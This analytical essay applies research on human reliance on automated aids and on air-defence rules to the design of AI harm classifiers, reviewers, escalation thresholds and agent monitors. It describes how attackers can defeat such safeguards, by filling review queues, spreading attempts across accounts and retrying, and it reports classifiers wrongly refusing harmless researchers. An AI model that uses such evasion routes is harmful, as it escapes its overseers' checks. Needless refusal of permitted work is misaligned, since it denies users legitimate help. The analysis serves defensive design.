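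Justin Hollands, who also worked on the Toronto experiments, described different results in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*. In his team's test of automatic target detection, people who knew the aid's bias followed it more, and they detected targets much better with the aid regardless of its bias. The two results on bias conflict, and it is unclear whether the difference in tasks explains why. Whether an aid improves detection probably depends on how good it is compared with the person using it.

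Information helps only if people can act on it. The players Bryant and Smith studied, for instance, gained nothing from knowing that their map was late. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that feedback meant to calibrate people's trust in an aid did not help them use it more accurately.

### False alarms, misses and a threat meter

Some errors by an aid do more damage than others. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, had 140 students and online workers search images of grassland for tanks. An augmented-reality display overlaid icons on the scene to mark the tanks. In half the conditions it left some tanks unmarked, and in the other half it marked some houses as tanks. The share of objects it treated correctly ranged from 25 to 100 percent.

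The aid that gave false alarms made people less accurate than they were without it, even when it gave fairly few, but the aid that missed tanks never did. People whose aid gave false alarms were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those whose aid missed tanks, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. They also spent less time on each scene as the false alarms increased, whereas the other group searched for longer as the misses increased. The two groups trusted their aids about equally.

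The comparison is not quite fair, because each block had 36 tanks or marked houses in total, so every false alarm also replaced a tank. At 25 percent reliability, the group with false alarms had only 9 tanks to find, while the other group had 36. Research on visual search shows that people tend to miss rare targets more often. The rarity of tanks cannot easily explain the harm from a few false alarms, when tanks were only slightly rarer, but it probably exaggerates the effect of many.

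*No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018) also starts from evidence that false alarms can cause more disuse of an aid than misses do. One possible reason is that people prefer an aid whose bias matches their own. Bartlett and McCarley tested this with a simulated baggage-screening task and found no such preference.

A graded estimate is not necessarily safer than a flag. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested 36 active-duty soldiers in virtual reality and analysed data from 29. A figure in clearly friendly, clearly hostile or blended camouflage walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away. In some blocks, a bar or a row of ten dots showed an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy. The estimate became more accurate as the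 figure approached.

These displays did not change the overall error rate, but they may have made soldiers less careful about calling a distant figure an enemy. When the camouflage was clear and the figure started far away, "enemy" answers were wrong 18 percent of the time without an estimate, 39 percent with the bar and 33 percent with the dots. "Friend" answers were wrong 37 to 39 percent of the time, with or without an estimate.

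The evidence for this is limited. The margins of error are wide, and the interval printed for the 39 percent figure runs from 1 to 22 percent, which must be a mistake. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see well. That would be sensible if the early estimates were good, but nobody can calculate how much soldiers should have relied on them without knowing how often they were right. Soldiers answered in only 3.3 seconds on average, so they may instead have acted before the estimate had improved.

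### Can students stand in for trained crews?

Together, the experiments show that people use imperfect aids but adjust poorly to an aid's reliability unless somebody tells them what it is. The results don't establish a general tendency to rely on aids too much or too little. People's stated trust is also a weak guide to their behavior. A 2026 study of trained aviators by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, found that their stated trust did not predict their use of automation, while a higher workload made them follow it more.

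Training doesn't remove the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interface design can lead even highly trained pilots to rely too much on automation. Training can also create misplaced reliance, as it did among the Patriot crews of 2003. A crew that has shot down a friendly jet has a stronger reason to stop trusting its aid than any student in a laboratory.

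Students are therefore a reasonable guide to which mistakes are possible, but a poor one to how common those mistakes are among professional crews. Crews have more practice than students and far more to lose. They also work in teams, under rules that may forbid them to ignore a warning or to act on one alone.

Like the students looking for mines, people who review a classifier's flags don't find out whether their decisions were right. A reviewer may handle thousands of flags without learning how reliable they are, because the harm from a wrongly cleared request usually happens where the reviewer can't see it, if it happens at all.

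### What the threshold does to a reviewer

An operator who lowers a classifier's threshold changes what its flags mean, as Knocton and colleagues did with the sonar aid. In the worked example, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 66 at the best threshold (c = 0.77), but by only 10 if the operator lowers c to −0.2. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 should then raise their own criterion by about 0.6. A reviewer who doesn't know about the change has no reason to do so, and will wrongly uphold too many flags.

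Operators should therefore tell reviewers about every threshold change and the new share of flags that are correct. They could also show the classifier's score, corrected for the base rate, since a request that barely crosses the threshold and one that far exceeds it deserve different treatment. The results of Neyedli and colleagues support putting that information next to the flag, though the results from the soldiers in virtual reality are a reason to test the display first.

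### Does a human check make a low threshold harmless?

A good human reviewer justifies a lower threshold, which flags more doubtful cases, because the reviewer can clear the false alarms. But false alarms may still do some harm even when someone reviews them.

Suppose a reviewer upholds a share k of harmful flags and a share u of harmless ones, and that the system refuses a request only if the reviewer upholds the flag. A false alarm now leads to a false refusal only with probability u, and a correct flag prevents harm only with probability k. If reviewing costs nothing, the classifier's best β becomes

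β = [(1 − p) / p] × [u × C_F] / [k × C_M]

When k is 90 percent and u is 5 percent, β falls from 10 to 0.56, and the best c falls from 0.77 to −0.2. The next table shows the results for a million requests, 100 of them harmful, assuming each missed harm is as bad as 1,000 false refusals.

| Arrangement | Flags | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Total, in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
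| c = 0.77, no reviewer | 11,800 | 77 | 11,700 | 35,000 |
| c = 0.77, reviewer upholds 90% of harmful flags | 11,800 | 69 | 580 | 31,500 |
| c = −0.2, reviewer upholds 90% of harmful flags | 96,200 | 86 | 4,800 | 18,900 |
| c = −0.2, reviewer upholds 50% of harmful flags | 96,200 | 48 | 4,800 | 57,000 |

A reviewer who sees only flagged requests can release some of them but cannot stop harmful requests that the classifier missed. At the same threshold, adding a reviewer therefore never reduces missed harm and usually increases it. In the table, the system stops 77 harmful requests without a reviewer and 69 with one. The reviewer helps by reducing false refusals, which lets the operator lower the threshold.

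That gain disappears if the reviewer gets worse. At the lower threshold, the reviewer has to uphold at least 73 percent of correct flags for the system to do better than the classifier alone. If the reviewer upholds only 50 percent, the system does much worse than the classifier alone, even though it refuses fewer harmless users.

Lowering the threshold could itself cause such a decline. The share of flags that are right falls from 1 in 153 to about 1 in 1,000, and reviewers see eight times as many flags. Both changes encourage reviewers to clear requests quickly. In the tank search, people who saw more false alarms searched for less time. If reviewers caught only 13.6 percent of the harmful requests flagged, the rate at which Anthropic's software testers refused dangerous commands, the system would stop 13 of the 100 harmful requests. Reviewers should do better than those testers because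 they know a classifier has flagged each request, while the testers had no such warning. An operator still needs to measure how much better.

Reviewing also takes time, which the table leaves out. At one minute per flag, the lower threshold requires about 1,600 hours of work per million requests, and the higher one about 200. If users have to wait for the decision, the lower threshold delays nearly one harmless request in ten. If the model answers before the review, the reviewer may be able to stop the next request but can't prevent the harm from this one. Suppose each review is a tenth as bad as a false refusal, counting both the delay and the reviewer's time. The best c is then about 0.17, lower than without a reviewer but well above −0.2.

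A low threshold with human review can therefore work well, but the operator has to choose the threshold and the amount of review together. The operator should also test reviewers at the number of flags they will face in use, since people who do well with a hundred flags a day may not do well with a thousand.

### A second model that sees the first one's verdict

An operator can replace the reviewer with another AI model, which does not get bored and can check every flag at once. But a second model that is given the first one's verdict may also rely on it too much or too little. This reliance is easier to measure in a model than in people. The operator can give the model the same labelled requests twice, once saying that a classifier flagged them and once saying that it did not, and start afresh each time so that the model has no memory of its earlier answer. The change in c measures the model's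 reliance, which the operator can compare with the best gap from the formula above.

Hiding the verdict from the second model avoids this problem, because that model then classifies the request based only on its content and the operator combines the two results. If the models err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. A flag with a ratio of 66 and a second result with a ratio of 10 together raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 6 percent.

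The same calculation gives a badly wrong answer if the second model's opinion already takes the flag into account. That opinion then has a ratio of 660, and an operator who multiplies by the flag's ratio of 66 again would put the chance of harm at 81 percent. Counting the flag twice could lead the operator to close an account on weak suspicion.

Hiding the first model's verdict from the second does not guarantee that their errors are independent. Two models trained on similar data may both mistake a security researcher for an attacker, just as two Patriot batteries may have reported the same false missile. An operator can check for this by measuring how often the second model flags harmless requests that the first wrongly flagged. If that rate is much higher than for other harmless requests, the second model's agreement is weaker evidence of harm than its overall false-alarm rate suggests.

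## More than two answers: escalation and layered thresholds

American air-defence crews can label a contact neutral or unknown as well as friend or enemy, and they can look for better evidence about an unknown contact while they track it. Their orders determine whether they may fire on it in the meantime. A harm classifier can work in a similar way if it has two thresholds instead of one. The system answers requests that score below the lower threshold, refuses those that score above the upper one, and escalates the rest by sending them to a slower or more expensive check.

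### Three rules for unknown contacts

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a manual for American forces, defines three weapons control statuses:

| Status | Contact identified as hostile | Unknown contact |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire |
| Weapons tight (normal) | May fire | Hold fire |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on orders from above | Only in self-defence or on orders from above |

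Under weapons tight, a crew needs evidence that a contact is hostile before firing, while under weapons free it may fire at any contact that hasn't been identified as friendly. If 2 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer a query and nothing else identifies them, a crew under weapons free may fire on any of that 2 percent. Weapons free can still make sense around an important government building, where friendly aircraft have little reason to fly.

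Commanders can set a different weapons status for each area and type of weapon. They also announce how likely an attack is, from white (improbable) through yellow (probable) to red (imminent or under way). According to the manual, a new warning level should not automatically lead to any particular action, but it is a reason to reconsider the weapons status. This fits the theory, because the warning level is roughly a base rate, and the best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. In a mass attack that might include weapons of mass destruction, for example, a commander may accept more friendly fire to reduce the chance that any missile gets through.

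The manual also provides for escalation. Crews normally must ask a higher command before firing on an aircraft, but a ballistic missile leaves too little time for that, so the firing unit normally decides. Permission to prepare a shot is separate from permission to take it. In Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, that separation failed because the batteries were in automatic mode when the order came to ready the launchers.

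### When a check is worth its cost

Let r be the cost of reviewing one request, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. As before, answering costs q × C_M on average and refusing costs (1 − q) × C_F, where q is the chance that the request is harmful. Reviewing it costs r either way. Review is therefore the cheapest option when r is lower than both of the other costs, which means when

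r / C_M < q < 1 − r / C_F

Suppose again that a missed harm is as bad as 1,000 false refusals, so C_M is 1,000 and C_F is 1, and that a review is a twentieth as bad as a false refusal, so r is 0.05. The operator should then escalate every request with a chance of harm between 0.005 percent and 95 percent. The band is this wide because a review is much less bad than either mistake. It narrows as r rises and disappears when r is just under 1, which leaves a single threshold at 1 in 1,001.

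If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, the average request has a 0.01 percent chance of harm, which is twice the lower threshold. The operator should therefore escalate a request unless its content is at least twice as likely to appear in a harmless request as in a harmful one. With a d′ of 3, that means reviewing about 10 percent of traffic. In a million requests, 100 would be harmful, and the system would stop 96 of them while refusing almost no harmless ones. The misses and reviews together would be as bad as about 9,300 false refusals, compared with 35,000 for the best single threshold without review.

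*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) credits Chow (1970) with the version of this rule for two equally bad errors, and *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for errors that are not equally bad. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes a medical version, in which the doctor gives no treatment if the disease is unlikely enough, treats without testing if it is likely enough, and tests only in between. This version also accounts for the test's errors and risks, which the simple rule leaves out.

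### Fallible, slow and scarce review

Suppose the reviewer upholds a share k of the harmful requests and a share u of the harmless ones, whatever their scores. Escalation is then the best choice when

(r + u × C_F) / (k × C_M + u × C_F) < q < [(1 − u) × C_F − r] / [(1 − u) × C_F + (1 − k) × C_M]

| Review | Escalate if the chance of harm is between |
|---|---|
| Never wrong, r = 0.05 | 0.005% and 95% |
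| Never wrong, r = 0.5 | 0.05% and 50% |
| Upholds 99% of harmful and 5% of harmless, r = 0.05 | 0.01% and 8% |
| Upholds 90% of harmful and 5% of harmless, r = 0.05 | 0.01% and 0.9% |

If the reviewer misses one harmful request in ten, the upper threshold for refusing outright falls from 95 percent to less than 1 percent. Suppose a request has a 5 percent chance of being harmful. Refusing it outright causes at most one false refusal. Escalating it leaves a 0.5 percent chance that it is harmful and the reviewer lets it through. Since one missed harmful request counts as much as 1,000 false refusals, that risk is as bad as five false refusals.

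Operators with fallible reviewers should therefore refuse the highest-scoring requests without review, even though most of them are harmless. In the worked example, about 1,400 requests in a million score above the upper threshold, and 50 of those are harmful. Refusing the other 1,350 may seem unfair to the users who sent them. An operator could let those users appeal, but an appeal is also a review, so it is just as prone to error if the reviewer is no better.

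Kramár and colleagues combined their cyberattack probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, using two thresholds. The system used the probe's answer when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining prompts to Flash. When it sent about 8 percent of prompts to Flash, the system had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more than the best share made the results worse, as expected, since Flash also makes mistakes. But the margins of error are wide, so the gain is uncertain.

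The results for the filter Jev are less encouraging. The two-threshold version used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, and Jev checked the model's answers to prompts that scored in between. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* reports that this version failed to answer 4 percent of the safe prompts and answered 5.6 percent of the harmful ones. A single threshold of 0.765 also failed to answer 4 percent of the safe prompts, but it answered only 4.6 percent of the harmful ones. Tuning all the thresholds together gave the two-threshold version a small lead, but the lead disappeared on prompts that weren't used for tuning.

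The second check was weak. Jev blocked 13 of the 79 answers it reviewed, but a researcher who read those 13 judged six safe. Jev had also done the first check, and it did not have the user's question when it checked the answer. A second stage is unlikely to help much unless it is more accurate than the first or has evidence that the first lacked.

A slower review raises r, because r includes the harm done by waiting. Some cases must be decided immediately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff direct a firing unit that has lost all communications to decide for itself under its latest orders. An operator needs a similar rule for when no reviewer is available. Returning to the single threshold of 1 in 1,001 would be better than answering or refusing everything in the band. Answering everything would let through requests that are very probably harmful, and refusing everything would turn away a tenth of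 all users in the worked example.

When reviewers are scarce, the operator can limit the share of requests they see. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors under such a limit. The limit has the same effect as raising r until few enough requests go to review. If reviewers in the first example could handle only 5 percent of traffic instead of 10, the operator should act as if r were about 0.15, which would raise the lower threshold from 0.005 to 0.015 percent.

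Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, studied the reverse problem, in which a hospital wants to use as few tests as possible while keeping its error rate below a limit. They proved that if the limit applies to the average error rate, it is optimal to test only patients whose chance of disease falls in a middle band. Their band is centred on 50 percent because they count both kinds of error equally, but the centre should be far lower for a harm classifier.

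Neither method accounts for attackers who try to use up the reviewers' time. An attacker could fill the review queue with thousands of borderline requests, then send a dangerous one. The system should therefore not answer requests without review just because the queue is full.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe first screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity as it writes, which takes almost no extra computation. If the probe's score passes a low threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic trained from a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving 55 percent of the weight to the probe, to decide whether to refuse.

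From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of the traffic for refusal, so roughly 1 in 110 escalated exchanges was flagged.

The first threshold has to be low because the second classifier never sees what the probe lets through. Suppose that two classifiers each catch 77 percent of harmful requests and flag 1.2 percent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent:

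| Rule for refusing | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 77% | 1.2% |
| Both must flag | 59% | 0.014% |
| Either may flag | 95% | 2.3% |

Requiring both flags loses many hits. Lowering the first threshold until that stage flags 5.5 percent of harmless requests would recover about two-thirds of them. The first stage would then catch about 92 percent of harmful requests, and the pair would stop 71 percent of harmful requests and refuse about 0.06 percent of harmless ones. False refusals would still be far rarer than with one classifier. Layered air defence is more like the last row of the table, since several weapons may each get a chance to stop the same missile.

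Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The first is their version of the previous generation, with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs:

| System | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two stages, no probe | 28 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
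| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

With the probe, the system needed about one-eighth as much computation as the two-stage version without one, but refusals rose from 0.036 to 0.050 percent. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1 percent to computation when it guards Claude Opus 4. The last column is uncertain because the final system's score rests on one weakness found in 198,000 attempts. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8 per 100,000, so the test alone does not show that the final system is harder to defeat than the previous generation.

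Two stages help less if they make the same mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that a model and a differently prompted copy of it tend to fail on the same inputs, so the second may add little except delay. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. But they measured this on attempted attacks, so the result mostly concerns shared misses and gives little idea of how often both stages would wrongly flag the same chemist.

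### What a refusal rate leaves out

Anthropic compares the 0.05 percent refusal rate with 0.38 percent for its original classifiers, a fall of 87 percent. Only part of that fall can safely be credited to the new design, because the traffic was different and the thresholds may have differed in strictness. The fall from the 0.073 percent in the table is about a third.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05 percent as a share of harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that were refused, which includes correct refusals. If 1 in 10,000 queries was harmful and the system refused all of those, a fifth of the refusals were correct and the false-refusal rate was 0.04 percent. If almost no queries were harmful, nearly all the refusals were false. So 0.05 percent is close to the highest the false-refusal rate could have been, and it doesn't measure how much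 harm the system missed.

The run was also a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored real traffic without acting on it. In normal use, people who are refused may reword their request and try again, which could change the rate.

Newer figures are harder to interpret. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* points out that Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, fewer than 5 percent of sessions, does not give the rate of false refusals. A session can also include many requests. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 still blocks work in fields such as virology and toxicology, even after Anthropic cut biology blocks in August 2026. A fall in blocks does not by itself show how many of the newly allowed requests are harmless.

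### Five attempts

If a classifier catches 77 percent of harmful requests and an attacker makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.77⁵, or 73 percent. The chance that the classifier flags at least one of the five is 1 − 0.23⁵, or more than 99.9 percent. An operator who treats every request separately will probably fail to stop this attacker. Keeping a record of flags across requests will almost certainly give the operator some warning, though it may come after a successful attempt.

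A single flag is weak evidence of an attack, because a harmless user who sends 100 ordinary requests has a 69 percent chance of receiving at least one. Several flags in a row seem much more convincing. If 1 in 10,000 users is an attacker and false alarms occur at random across all harmless users, three flags in a row raise the chance that the user is an attacker to 97 percent.

But some harmless users trigger more false alarms than others. A toxicologist, for example, may trigger the classifier with nearly every question. The last column of the next table assumes that 1 in 100 harmless users is a specialist whom the classifier flags as often as it flags an attacker, and that the overall false-alarm rate stays the same.

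| Flags in a row | Chance of an attacker, if harmless users are all alike | Chance of an attacker, if 1 in 100 is such a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| 2 | 30% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 1% |

In the last column, flags after the second add almost no information. Repeated flags indicate that the user is either an attacker or a specialist, and there are 100 specialists for every attacker. An operator who closed accounts after three flags would mostly close specialists' accounts.

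To tell the two groups apart, the operator needs a different kind of evidence, such as verification or a shift from general questions to requests for instructions on causing harm. Rewording a refused request is not very suspicious, since honest users do it too. Anthropic's support page lists editing a blocked message and trying again as one option.

Operators can also make repeated attempts expensive. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks. The charge applies to blocks by the classifiers for biology, distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers) and frontier model development, the categories where Anthropic's false-alarm rates are lowest. This limits unfair charges, but a biologist whom the classifier wrongly blocks is still charged.

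### The privacy cost of remembering

Combining evidence from several requests requires keeping records of what each user asked, and nearly all of those records are about harmless people. In the example with a perfect reviewer, the reviewer would read about a tenth of all requests, and only about 1 in 1,000 of those would be harmful. People ask AI models about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles, and some would stop if they thought a stranger might read the conversation.

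r should include this loss of privacy. If that raised r from 0.05 to 0.5, the operator should review only requests with at least a 0.05 percent chance of harm, ten times the earlier minimum. An automated second stage reduces privacy less, since no person reads a request unless both stages flag it. The operator could also keep only the scores and subjects of flagged requests and delete them after a few weeks. This would lose some protection, because a patient attacker could spread the attempts over a longer period.

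Account records are also unreliable when each account does not correspond to one person. One attacker can open five accounts and make one attempt from each. Twenty researchers in a university laboratory may share an account, so their flags add up as if one person had caused them all. Linking accounts by payment card or device would help with the first problem but would require more personal data.

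### From refusal to fallback

A system can also respond to a flag with something milder than a refusal. When a biology request to Fable 5 is flagged, for example, a weaker model, Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic says Opus 5 cannot give a malicious user as much help. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a rough idea of how much performance users lose with such a fallback. On Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to an older fallback model, Opus 4.8.

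If that gap is typical, a wrongly diverted user loses about a quarter as much as a wrongly refused one. With a d′ of 3, cutting C_F to a quarter lowers the best c by 0.46. The comparison is rough because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. The weaker model may also give an attacker some help, which would lower C_M and offset part of the drop in c.

### Agents: log, ask, pause or halt

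When an AI agent is about to take a doubtful action, a monitor can log it for later, ask the user, pause the agent for a stronger check, or halt the task. Each response costs something if the action is harmless and prevents some share of the harm if it is not. Moving from one response to a stronger one is worthwhile when the odds of harm exceed

(extra cost if harmless) / (extra share of harm prevented × C_M)

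The next table uses invented costs, with the cost of halting a harmless task set at 1 and C_M at 1,000. The figure for asking assumes that users refuse dangerous commands about as often as Anthropic's software testers did.

| Response | Cost if harmless | Harm prevented | Best if the chance of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0 | 0% | Below 0.01% |
| Ask the user | 0.02 | 14% | Never |
| Pause for a stronger check | 0.1 | 90% | 0.01% to 0.9% |
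| Halt | 1 | 100% | Above 0.9% |

Asking the user is never the best choice here because it prevents so little harm, even though it is only a fifth as burdensome as a pause. It would be worth using only if it were less than about 15 percent as burdensome. Users have information that a monitor lacks, such as whether they still need a folder that the agent is about to delete, so asking should work better for checking what the user wants than for spotting technical dangers. It offers no protection against a user who intends the harm.

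A stronger check does not always justify its cost either. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested a monitor that accepted or rejected an agent's planned actions after a short check and escalated uncertain cases to a longer one. Escalation was clearly better than the short check alone in only two of six settings, and in those two it cost 12 to 23 percent more. Even those gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used for the test.

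Delay can also do harm. An agent repairing a server during an attack leaves the server exposed while it waits for approval. If the operator can easily undo an action, it may be better to let the agent act and have the operator check the log afterwards. But a later check cannot reverse sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. The thresholds for pausing should therefore depend on the type of action, just as the level at which officers decide whether to fire depends on the type of target.

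An operator who halts an agent also has to decide what to do about actions already under way. American air defence has two orders for this. "Cease engagement" stops further shots at a target but lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop those as well, if possible. An agent's operator similarly needs one command that prevents new actions and another that interrupts the current one. Interrupting a database update halfway through could damage the data more than letting it finish.

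Operators should decide in advance who can give these commands. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) warns that coordination among local, state and federal agencies can delay the defence of a base inside the United States unless commanders plan for it. An AI agent can issue many commands in the time it takes an employee to find the right manager, so the person watching the monitor should be able to pause it without asking anyone. A mistaken pause usually does little harm, and someone more senior can then decide whether to halt the task.
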